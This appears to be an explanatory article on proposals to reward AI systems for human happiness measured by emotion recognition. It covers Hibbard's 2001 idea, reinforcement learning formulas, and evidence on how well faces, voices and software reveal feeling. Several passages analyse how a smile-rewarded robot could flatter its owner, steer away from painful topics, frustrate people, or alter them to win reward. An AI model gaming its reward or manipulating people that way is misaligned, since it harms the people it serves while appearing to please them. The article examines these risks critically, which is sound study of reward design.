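# Human happiness as a reward for AI, and what emotion recognition can measure

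## What does it mean to reward a machine for human happiness?

Rewarding a machine for human happiness is a proposed way for an artificial intelligence to learn what to do. Designers give the machine cameras, microphones or other sensors, and a program that uses them to estimate how people feel. The machine then learns by trial and error to act in ways that raise the estimate. The proposal responds to an old difficulty, which is that nobody can write down in advance everything that acting in people's interest involves. It relies instead on the fact that people show, more or less, when things are going well for them.

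The idea depends on emotion recognition, the field of computing that infers feelings from facial movement, tone of voice, posture, bodily measures such as heart rate, or a person's choice of words. These inputs are emotion signals, and a recogniser is a program that turns them into a label or a score. Happiness here means a felt state or an attitude to one's life. Wellbeing, or welfare, means how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about whether happiness is the whole of wellbeing, and the proposal requires taking a position on that question.

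The example here is a household robot that can talk, cook, fetch things and play music. It has a camera facing its owner, and its designers reward it whenever the owner smiles.

### Learning from rewards

The proposal relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving a number, called the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. In the standard account, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) follows, the agent begins without knowing which actions bring reward and has to explore. At each step it starts in some state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The agent learns a policy, which is a mapping from states to actions.

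For the household assistant, the state might include the time of day, the room and the owner's last sentence. The reward is 1 if the owner smiles after the robot acts and 0 otherwise. At first the robot acts more or less at random. Actions that tend to come before smiles then become more frequent, and nobody has to explain to the robot why the owner smiled.

An agent that looked only at the next reward would be short-sighted, so the usual aim is to make a weighted sum of all later rewards as large as possible:

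G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ is the reward at the one after, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. Suppose the robot can either tell a joke, for an immediate reward of 1, or help its owner write to an estranged sister, for a reward of 2 that comes only at the eleventh step. With γ at 0.9, the letter is worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so the robot should tell the joke. With γ at 0.99, the letter is worth about 1.8, so the robot should help with the letter. The designers' choice of γ changes what the robot should do, even though the owner's tastes stay the same.

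The proposal fills in where the rewards come from. If oₜ is what the sensors record of people at step t, and H is the recogniser, then

rₜ = H(oₜ), so that G = H(o₁) + γH(o₂) + γ²H(o₃) + …

and learning searches for the policy with the highest expected G. The formula has no term for the owner's happiness and none for the owner's wellbeing. It has only H, a proxy: a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

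H can take several forms. The simplest is a predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether the person is happy in a given situation. Psychologists often describe feelings on two scales instead. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Delight at good news and contentment over a book both have high valence, but they differ in arousal, and delight is much more likely to show on the face. A robot rewarded for smiles would therefore get little reward for letting its owner read undisturbed.

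### Hibbard's proposal of 2001

The clearest early statement of the idea is *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a short column in the magazine *Computer Graphics* by Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked on visualisation software. It summarises a book draft that he had put online as *Götterdämmerung* (2001). Hibbard expected intelligent machines to develop within about a hundred years, in the servers of the internet, where they would come to know billions of people intimately. In a 2002 conference paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, he argued that the danger lay in this knowledge, because a mind that understood everyone's dealings with everyone else could manipulate society in ways no human would understand.

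Hibbard's remedy has two stages. Engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then build what those machines learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that making people happy reinforces a machine's behaviour and making them unhappy discourages it. Hibbard called the intended outcome "unconditional love for all humans". In the formula, the first stage learns H from examples, and the second freezes H and uses it for reinforcement learning. He thought the first stage was the easy part, writing in the 2002 paper that learning to recognise happiness "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines.

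Hibbard was arguing against controlling machines with laws, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics from 1942. Those laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, then require it to obey orders, and then to protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply. He compared them to expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which had failed to produce intelligence because the world is too complicated for any fixed set of rules. He also worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer might. The 2002 paper argues that there is no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, and that the cases will be too complex for humans to judge. On this view, minds learn judgement, so people should intervene in the values that guide the learning.

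This is a persuasive argument against written rules, but it may also apply to a recogniser. Somebody has to label the faces the recogniser learns from, and training still produces a fixed rule, although nobody wrote it and it is hard to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the related argument in *Magical Categories* that no set of example smiles settles what should count as a smile in cases unlike the examples.

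Hibbard also gave a positive reason in 2002: democracy trusts people to be the best judges of their own interests, and a machine that responds to their happiness would do the same. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) argues that one could try to design a complex formula for human wellbeing, but that letting each person express it through happiness shows more respect for freedom. This is probably the proposal's most attractive feature. A machine that responded to people's reactions would at least have to please them, while a committee's formula for the good life could lead it to override them.

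### His cautions

In the column, Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that could reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose five people live with the household assistant, and H scores each of them from −5 to 5. Four score 3, and the fifth, who is ill and miserable, scores −4, so the average is 1.6. If the fifth person dies, the average rises to 3. Hibbard's model was instead a mother's love for her children, in which she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

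Reinforcement learning cannot follow Hibbard's warning exactly as he worded it, because the agent receives one number at each step however many people there are. But designers can choose how to combine people's scores into that number. In a 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, Hibbard suggested that unhappiness should probably weigh much more than happiness, which would be a numerical version of the mother's attention. He also suggested that people might still be counted after death, at the lowest possible score. Counting the dead this way lowers the household's average to 1.4 after the death. It gives no protection, though, to someone already at −5 with no prospect of improvement, whose death would not reduce the machine's reward.

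He also proposed in the column that machines learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict the prices of securities, and use those predictions as values. In 2004 he added that powerful machines should weight the long term heavily, to keep them from serving immediate pleasure that leads to later misery. This corresponds to a γ close to 1, which makes the assistant choose the letter over the joke. Forecasting also adds a second source of error, because the machine can misjudge a person's happiness next year as well as the happiness it reads from their face now.

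The column also suggests predicting measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth, and using them as values alongside happiness. Hibbard did not say how to weigh these values against each other. An assistant that scored both smiles and blood pressure would need such a weighting to decide how to respond whenever its owner reached for the salt.

Love usually includes wanting to be with the person one loves, and Hibbard thought it could be dangerous to build that into a machine, since people sometimes want to be alone. He suggested rewarding machines when people want their company, so that they would try to attract people without forcing themselves on anyone. An assistant with that reward would still have an incentive to make people miss it. Hibbard also ruled out any values in the machine's own interest, because he thought people would understand its thoughts too poorly to resolve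 a conflict between its interests and theirs. He wanted regulations to enforce all this, similar to the safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

By 2004 Hibbard no longer wanted a fixed recogniser. One set of learning processes would keep relearning who counts as human and what their happiness looks like, checked against the agreement of the people it currently recognised, while another set learned how to act. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract* (2008), he specified that happiness meant long-term life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going, rather than short-term euphoria. This change matters because a camera can catch a smile that lasts a few seconds, but people mostly report their life satisfaction when somebody asks.

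### Recent relatives

The two-stage design is now common, although it usually scores something other than happiness. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning, describes how developers of language models commonly train a reward model on human feedback about which of several outputs is better, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The person giving that feedback typically judges an answer on reading it, whereas Hibbard's recogniser would score people's happiness after the machine had acted on their lives.

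In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the prominent reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for a move in Hibbard's direction. They say that a rater who judges an action without seeing its consequences limits what the agent can discover. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of the action. For example, a user might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired exercise left them or how bad a headache is. Possible signals include heart rate, exam results, likes, profit, and pleasure and pain. A neural network would choose and combine signals according to each user's goal, rather than maximise one signal for everyone, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct the network over time. This is more flexible than a fixed H, but the user's satisfaction is still the ultimate goal, as happiness was for Hibbard. Other researchers have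 since trained conversational systems directly on emotion scores.

### Three links

Rewarding the household assistant for smiles will lead it to improve its owner's life only if smiles show what the owner feels, those feelings track the owner's wellbeing, and rewarding the smile score produces the behaviour the designers intended. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

The owner's expression does not always match what the owner feels. The owner may smile out of politeness at a bad joke, or from embarrassment when the robot has dropped a plate in front of guests. When the owner is reading the book contentedly, the camera records a blank face. In all three cases, H scores the expression correctly but does not reflect how happy the owner is.

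The gap between feeling and wellbeing is a different kind of problem, which better sensors cannot solve. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* offers a useful test for any measure that designers might want a machine to serve, which is whether a high score would have to be good for the person whose life is being scored. The owner might drink alone most evenings while the robot pours the wine, praises the owner's opinions and never mentions the letters from the owner's sister, and the owner's smiles might be sincere. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is what makes a life good, can object only to what such evenings lead to. On a desire theory, what matters is whether the owner is getting what he or she wants, which may well include contact with the sister. On objective-list theories, friendship and health are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure, so the owner's life is already going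 badly.

Rewarding a robot for smiles may also teach it behaviour its designers didn't intend. They hoped for smiles that come from a better life, but the formula gives the same reward for a smile however it comes about, and training reinforces whatever produces smiles. Steering the conversation away from money and doctors may work very well. Training can also give the robot a habit instead of an aim. If cheerful music produced most of the smiles during its first months, the robot may go on playing it through a week of mourning. A capable enough machine could also change the owner instead of the owner's circumstances. Hibbard conceded this flaw in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that such a machine would modify people so that it could satisfy them more easily.

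## What do faces and voices show about how a person feels?

If a robot is rewarded when people smile, its reward tracks their happiness only as well as their smiles do. Scientists have argued about how closely smiles and happiness are linked since Charles Darwin published *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* in 1872. Nearly all of them agree that faces and voices carry some information about feeling, but they disagree about how much and about what expressions are for.

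Much of the research on faces uses the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks facial movement into numbered action units, each of which corresponds roughly to one muscle or group of muscles. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. The system describes only movement, so a coder can record a smile without deciding whether the person is happy.

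### Four accounts of expression

Basic emotion theory, whose best-known defender was Ekman, holds that a few emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved together with typical facial movements that signal them. The theory allows that people add or drop movements and follow display rules, which are learned customs about when to hide, exaggerate or replace an expression. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) recount the most famous evidence in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Ekman asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans identified the emotions with high accuracy, and the New Guineans recognised emotions in faces that Americans had posed. The paper also describes a study of 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics, in which athletes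 from different parts of the world made similar expressions when they won, and likewise when they lost. Later versions of the theory are broader. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch.

In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, "anger" names a category of episodes that differ in movement, bodily change and feeling. The brain assembles each episode from past experience, the state of the body and the situation. An angry person might scowl, smile or sit still, depending on what will help. The best evidence for her view is that researchers have looked hard for something constant in each emotion and have not found it. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) cite analyses of hundreds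 of experiments in which no emotion had its own reliable pattern of bodily change; in anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same. They concede that current instruments may be too crude to detect an orderly pattern that varies with the situation.

In Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, facial movements signal to other people what someone wants or is likely to do. A smile may invite company or offer peace, even if the person smiling isn't happy. Some of the evidence hardest to reconcile with Ekman's basic emotion theory comes from Carlos Crivelli and his colleagues. They showed Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea the wide-eyed, gasping face that expresses fear according to the theory, and the islanders read it as angry and threatening.

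Alan Cowen and Keltner keep the link between feeling and expression but give up the short list of emotions. They describe about two dozen kinds of emotion that blend into one another, as do their expressions. In a study of millions of online videos, they and their colleagues used software to match faces with occasions such as weddings, fireworks and sporting competitions. They report 16 patterns of facial movement, and that 70% of the variance in how faces went with contexts was preserved across 12 world regions (quoted in Bownds, 2020). That consistency is impressive, but nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and people choose which moments to film and post. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later study guided by the same theory, includes participants' own reports of their feelings. It covers 45,231 facial reactions, mostly from North America,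 Europe and Japan, to 2,185 videos. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and participants' facial movements predicted at least 12 of these, despite what the researchers call "massive individual differences in experience".

If Ekman is right, the household assistant should be able to detect its owner's happiness with a good camera, unless the owner hides it or feels it too weakly for it to show. If Barrett is right, the assistant also needs information about the situation and the owner's history. If Fridlund is right, a smile mostly shows what the owner wants from whoever is watching, which may be the assistant.

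### How often the face goes with the feeling

Researchers test these claims by measuring reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often a feeling produces the predicted expression, for example how often happy people smile. Specificity is how rarely the expression appears without that feeling, for example how rarely people smile when they are not happy. Barrett and colleagues follow the convention of treating rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

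A recogniser has to reason in the other direction, from the smile to the feeling. By Bayes' rule,

P(happy | smile) = P(smile | happy) × P(happy) ÷ P(smile)

As an invented example, suppose the owner is happy 30% of the time and smiles during 35% of happy moments and 10% of other moments. A smile then raises the probability that the owner is happy from 30% to 60%. The absence of a smile lowers it only to about 24%, so the robot learns very little from the blank face of an owner reading contentedly. If the owner is polite and smiles during 20% of other moments, but still 35% of happy ones, a smile raises the probability only to about 43%.

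Measured reliability is low. Barrett and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 76 studies and 4,487 participants. During emotional episodes, the predicted face appeared 22% of the time on average, ranging from 11% to 35% across emotions. The published version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), reports an average co-occurrence of .13 for complete expressions alone and .23 when partial ones are included. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it averaged .30, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces.

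Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They argue that the link is strong for the field, up to one and a half times as large as a typical finding in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behaviour. They add that Durán and Fernández-Dols made the link look weaker than it is by leaving out studies that follow the same person over time, and by not counting amusement as happiness in the main analysis.

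The two sides are partly answering different questions. Witkower and colleagues make a good case that feelings and faces are connected. But a correlation of .30 means that differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the variation in expression, far too little to judge how one person feels from one look. The correlation may also be weak partly because most experiments rely on what participants report or on what the experimenter assumes a film or a spider will make them feel. Errors in either would weaken the correlation even if faces showed feelings perfectly.

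Less is known about specificity. Barrett and colleagues rate it as unknown for every kind of study of how healthy adults move their faces, because most researchers never report how often an expression appears without the feeling. This gap is more worrying for a reward, since training would also reinforce whatever makes people smile without making them happy.

### Smiles

Averages over six emotions may understate how well faces show happiness, the only one the proposal needs to measure. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, reviewed laboratory experiments and separated amusement from other pleasant feelings. The most informative studies follow one person through many moments and test whether that person smiles more when the feeling is stronger. For amusement at jokes, cartoons and funny films, the average correlations ran from .56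 to .73, which is high for this field. They were much lower for other pleasant feelings. When people looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, activity in the main smiling muscle correlated with their ratings at .04 for men and .36 for women in one experiment, and at about .30 overall in another. When people imagined happy scenes, the correlation was .19. A robot rewarded for smiles would therefore learn much more about whether it amused its owner than about whether its owner was content.

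Basic emotion theorists can reply that the pleasure was too faint to show, or that people were hiding it. Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that either explanation accounts for much of the mismatch. Using electrodes to detect invisible muscle activity does not generally improve the match between feeling and expression, and the match is usually poor even when people are alone. Amusement, by contrast, shows on the face even at moderate strength.

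Perhaps the cure is a better kind of smile. The Duchenne smile, which takes its name from a nineteenth-century French neurologist, combines unit 12 with unit 6, so that the eyes crinkle as well as the mouth. Ekman and others took it as the mark of real enjoyment, since they thought most people could not easily tighten the muscle around the eye on purpose. In two of his studies, people's reported happiness during films correlated at .60 with their smiling, though Reisenzein and colleagues suspect that the feeling at work was amusement. Later findings have damaged the idea from both sides. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced Duchenne smiles deliberately while not happy. And amused people often fail to produce them: in one experiment a single joke made 57% of participants smile, but only 23% gave a Duchenne smile. (A clowning experimenter, on the other hand, got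 one from everybody.)

Winning judo fighters almost certainly have something to be happy about, but Crivelli and two colleagues found Duchenne smiles in only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighter's reported happiness did. Context can even reverse the expected pattern. Penn State's textbook *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions* describes a study by George Bonanno and Keltner in which people gave Duchenne smiles and laughed while talking about injustice, but not while talking about happiness or pride.

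People also smile when things go wrong. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* mentions a study by Ehsan Hoque and colleagues in which people smiled during both a delightful task and a frustrating one. Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard describe the study in their 2012 paper, *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. For the frustrating task, they gave people a long online form that kept wiping out their answers, and about nine in ten smiled. When asked to act frustrated, about nine in ten did not smile, so acted examples would have suggested that frustrated people rarely do. Delighted smiles tended to build gradually, while frustrated ones came and went quickly. A household assistant that counted smiles from single pictures would miss that difference, so it could be rewarded for frustrating someone, for example by deleting their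 shopping list.

The presence of another person, especially a friend, also usually makes people smile and laugh more at something funny, even when they find it no funnier, according to experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues review. Fridlund found in 1991 that people watching a pleasant film smiled more when they believed a friend was watching it elsewhere. This supports his theory, because it suggests that even a solitary smile may have an imagined audience. It does not show that feeling is irrelevant, and for pleasant emotions other than amusement, company sometimes increases smiling and sometimes reduces it. A talking robot may well count as company, in which case its owner will smile at it partly out of politeness.

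Observers can easily misjudge how a person feels. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of lost luggage in which Klaus Scherer and Grazia Ceschi asked 110 airline passengers at a baggage counter, and the agents who served them, to rate the passengers' feelings. Independent judges then rated video clips of 40 of the conversations. Smiles that experts classify as "felt" correlated strongly with how good-humoured the agents and judges thought the passengers were, but only weakly with how good-humoured the passengers said they were. A recogniser trained on the judges' labels would learn to reproduce their mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

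Professional actors might seem likely to give the common expressions their best chance. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, took 604 published photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. A group of 839 people rated the written scenarios, without the photographs, for 13 emotions, and three experts coded the actors' faces. The researchers then compared each face with the predicted one using a match score:

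m = 2 × (action units the two faces share) ÷ (total action units in both)

A face with units 6, 12 and 25 (parted lips), compared with a predicted smile of 6 and 12, scores 2 × 2 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Across the photographs, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, and no emotion reached the strong level. When a program grouped the scenarios without emotions named in advance, the actors in one group shared a crinkled-eye smile, but their scenarios covered happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Still photographs of acting differ from ordinary life, and one photographer chose them all. Happiness was also among the better cases in *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, where people acting out scenarios clearly produced the predicted face only for happiness and surprise.

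### Pitch, loudness and tempo

A household robot can hear an owner in the next room even when it can't see their face. Pitch depends mainly on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, and loudness on the pressure of air from the lungs. Excitement, fear and anger change breathing and tighten muscles, including those of the throat, so they tend to alter pitch, loudness and tempo. Scherer calls such bodily influences "push" effects and contrasts them with "pull" effects, where people shape their voices or faces to fit a social model, as a receptionist does when answering the telephone.

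Patrik Juslin and Petri Laukka reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression in *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (2003). Simplified, the typical patterns are these:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Pitch | Loudness | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | unpleasant | high | high | loud | fast |
| Happiness | pleasant | high | high | fairly loud | fast |
| Fear | unpleasant | high | high | quiet, except in panic | fast |
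| Sadness | unpleasant | low | low | quiet | slow |
| Tenderness | pleasant | low | low | quiet | slow |

Anger and happiness look almost the same in the last three columns, and so do sadness and tenderness. This is why arousal is easier to hear in speech than valence. A robot with only these three measures could tell that its owner was worked up, but might not distinguish a family quarrel from a birthday party. Hearing valence depends more on finer features, such as the shape of the pitch contour and the quality of the sound. Smiling helps a little, because it changes the shape of the mouth and brightens the voice. People can often hear a smile over the telephone, but the doubts about what a smile means still apply.

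The table also describes a lively kind of happiness. Contentment is quieter and slower, so it is closer to sadness on these measures, and a person reading alone usually makes no sound.

Listeners can identify emotions from tone of voice much better than chance. Rainer Banse and Scherer, in *Acoustic Profiles in Vocal Emotion Expression* (1996), had 12 actors express 14 emotions in meaningless sentences, so that the words gave no clue to the emotion. Listeners picked the intended emotion 48% of the time, when guessing would have given about 7%. This is good evidence that tone conveys more than arousal. But listeners still chose the wrong emotion about half the time, even though the actors were trying to be understood. Most of the studies that Juslin and Laukka reviewed also used acted speech. People make the expected faces more consistently when posing than they do spontaneously, so acted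 voices probably exaggerate how clearly ordinary speech reveals feelings.

### Laughs, sighs and screams

Vocal bursts are short emotional sounds without words, such as laughs, sighs, gasps and screams. They make it easier to compare people who share no language. Disa Sauter, Frank Eisner, Ekman and Sophie Scott tested English listeners and Himba listeners from remote villages in northern Namibia for *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (2010). Each listener heard a short story about an emotional event and then chose which of two sounds fitted it. Both groups recognised the other's laughter as amusement, as well as the other's sounds for anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. They did not recognise most of the other's sounds for other pleasant states, such as achievement, relief and sensual pleasure.

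Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues returned to the Himba for *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014), playing them Western vocal bursts and letting them describe the sounds in their own words. Participants seldom gave the expected emotion terms, but their answers did reflect whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant and, to a lesser extent, how aroused it was. In speech, arousal is usually easier to hear than pleasantness. The difference is probably because vocal bursts include sounds as different as laughs and sobs. The result is fairly encouraging for a machine that only has to detect whether someone feels good or bad.

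In *Deep learning reveals what vocal bursts express in different cultures* (2023), Jeffrey Brooks, Cowen and colleagues asked 4,031 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate recorded vocal bursts and judge what they meant. They identified 24 kinds of sound, and the meanings people gave them were 79% preserved across the five countries. This is strong evidence that people in these countries share an understanding of vocal bursts, but weaker evidence about what people feel when they make them, because the participants were copying recordings.

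Robert Provine and his assistants observed 1,200 instances of people laughing in public places for *Laughter* (1996). Less than 20% followed anything like an attempt at humour, and much of the rest followed remarks such as a plain greeting or goodbye. Even a perfect laugh detector would mostly record sociable conversation, which is often pleasant, but a laugh alone does not show that it was.

### Culture and context

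Findings on how people in different cultures read faces depend heavily on the method. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults in Tanzania and 45 adults in the United States and asked them to label each one in their own words. The Americans gave the expected emotion word 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. The Hadza were also more likely to describe an action than a state of mind. Earlier studies had mostly asked people to choose from a short list, which raises agreement. Gendron and colleagues note that a list can make even invented emotions and made-up vocal sounds look universal. They also note that happiness is usually the only pleasant option on the list, so a person can identify it just by telling good from bad.

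Defenders of universality think the sceptics draw too much from such results. When Barrett put her case in the *New York Times*, Keltner and a co-author accused her of trying to undermine the science and wrote that the dispute belonged in scientific journals. The essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* is more conciliatory, arguing that each camp uses methods suited to refuting an extreme version of the other's view. Ekman's forced-choice tasks can show that expressions are not arbitrary customs, and Barrett's open-ended tasks can show that they do not match English emotion words one to one. The true correlation is between zero and perfect, so both sides can claim to have won. Barrett replied that the essay caricatured the view she opposes and that she also rejects weaker versions of it.

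The essay is persuasive about the experiments, but the compromise doesn't settle how closely smiling is tied to happiness, which the robot's designers need to know. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a recent review of facial expression research, reports general agreement that smiling goes with happiness more often than chance would predict, but calls the relationship weak and variable.

Gallant and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from 21 studies that people across cultures produce expressions in largely universal ways, with differences in detail. When recalling a happy time, for instance, Hmong Americans and European Americans moved their faces alike, except that fewer Hmong Americans smiled with the mouth but not the eyes. In an older experiment, Japanese students watching distressing films covered their feelings with smiles when a high-status experimenter was in the room, while Americans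 did not. Universal expressions aren't necessarily reliable, however, because a smile could be an equally weak sign of happiness in every country.

The textbook faces are also uncommon in daily life. In November 2026, KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* described a study in which Katie Hoemann and colleagues analysed monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months. The infants rarely saw a full face. When they did, the standard happy face was the most common of the predicted expressions, but it appeared only 12% of the time. The recordings do not show what the adults were feeling, so we cannot tell from them how often adults were happy without making the standard happy face. The recordings suggest that children learn to understand emotion from much more than the faces in the research photographs, including words, gestures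 and touch.

Adults use such surroundings too. In the actors study, Le Mau and colleagues had 842 people rate the faces alone and 845 others rate them together with the scenarios, and the emotion people saw in a face changed with the scenario. The strength of a feeling can also be hard to read from movement alone. Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, found that the movements viewers use to identify an emotion are highly distinct, but those they use to judge its intensity are not.

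This suggests that a household assistant would do best to learn its owner's habits over a long time. The owner may hum when content, for example, and grin in frustration when the computer crashes. Cameras and microphones alone would show only that the owner hums and grins. To learn what these habits mean, the assistant would need other evidence of how the owner felt, and usually the only way to get that is to ask.

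## How accurately can machines read emotion from faces and voices?

Emotion recognisers match human labels more than nine times in ten on some collections of photographs, but less than half the time on ordinary speech and on the faces of people watching emotional films. Their accuracy usually falls further when researchers compare their outputs with what people said they felt. This comparison is the relevant one for a machine rewarded for human happiness, but researchers seldom make it because most recognisers learn from strangers' labels.

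### From a face or a voice to a score

Programs that read faces usually work in stages. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that first finds the face and landmarks on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses the landmarks to rotate, crop and scale the picture so that every face has the same size and angle. Separate neural networks then estimate which action units are active and how strongly, name one of eight expressions, or give valence and arousal scores between −1 and 1.

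Older programs relied on features that engineers designed by hand. In recent ones, a neural network usually classifies the expression directly from the aligned image, using patterns it has learned, so it can be hard to tell why a face got its score.

Speech goes through a similar process. Engineers can measure pitch, loudness and tempo, but newer systems start from networks that have learned general patterns from large amounts of recorded speech. *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) also transcribes the words, passes them to a language network and combines the results. Large multimodal models, which accept pictures or sound as well as text, can skip these stages. A user can show one a video and ask what the person in it is feeling.

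All of these systems learn from labeled examples. In *Labels and Emotions*, Campolo traces how psychology came to supply the labels. Ekman's forced-choice experiments already had the form a learning program needs, with a picture as input and a label as output. Psychologists also had a practical reason to automate. In a 1992 report to the US National Science Foundation, Ekman and his co-authors estimated that measuring one minute of facial movement by hand took an hour, and that a coder needed about 100 hours of training. The report explained how a neural network could learn to do this work. The network starts with random settings, compares its output with the correct label, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

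In 2005, researchers at the University of Amsterdam tried their emotion-recognition software on a reproduction of the Mona Lisa. It scored her 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to The Seattle Times' *“Mona Lisa” smile is no mystery, scientists discover* (2005). The software needed a neutral picture of the same person for comparison, so the lead researcher, Nicu Sebe, blended the faces of ten women of Mediterranean ancestry into a substitute. His team meant the test as a fun demonstration and said the software was not designed to detect subtle emotions.

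The 83% is the share of its score that the program gave to happiness, out of the few labels it had. It doesn't mean that she was 83% of the way to perfect happiness, or that 83% of people with that smile are happy. Happiness was the only clearly pleasant label, so the program had no other label that suited a faint smile. Nobody could check the answer by asking her.

### How researchers keep score

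For labels such as "happy" and "angry", the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of answers that match the label. Accuracy can flatter a program when one label is very common. If 80% of clips are neutral, a program that always answers "neutral" scores 80%. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the program's "happy" answers are right) with recall (how many of the happy clips it finds):

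F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Averaging this over all the labels gives the macro-F1, in which a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

For continuous scores such as valence, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ ÷ (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here x stands for the program's scores and y for the labels, ρ is the correlation between them, σ is the standard deviation (how widely the values spread) and μ is the average. A CCC of 1 means that every score equals its label, and 0 means no agreement. Suppose the labels average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the program's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the correlation is 1, the CCC is 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.67, because the scores are too high on average and vary too little.

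That mistake would do little harm in a reward. If the household assistant's recogniser always halved its owner's valence and added 0.2, the same actions would still get the highest reward. Errors that depend on the situation or the person are more dangerous because they change which actions get the highest reward.

### Scores against observers' labels

How well models read expressions depends heavily on the images used to test them. The best expression model in Wu and colleagues' toolkit matched the labels on 93% of photographs in one widely used collection, RAF-DB, but on only 64% in another, AffectNet. On short videos, agreement ranged from 48%, on a collection with 11 possible labels, to 77%. The toolkit also classifies whether someone in a short clip is in pain. This task has only two possible answers, and the toolkit was right 76% of the time on one collection and 60% on another.

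A good score on one collection may not carry over to another. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) mentions a project that reported 94% accuracy with DeepFace, a popular free program. When Wu and colleagues ran DeepFace on five other collections, it scored between 27% and 57%.

Detecting the smile itself is easier, though still imperfect. On videos of spontaneous expressions, the model in *Facial-R1* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reached an F1 of 0.84 for raised lip corners and 0.74 for raised cheeks. The cheek movement, which is supposed to mark a Duchenne smile, was therefore harder to detect. The model also scored 92% on RAF-DB, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI that had no special training for the task.

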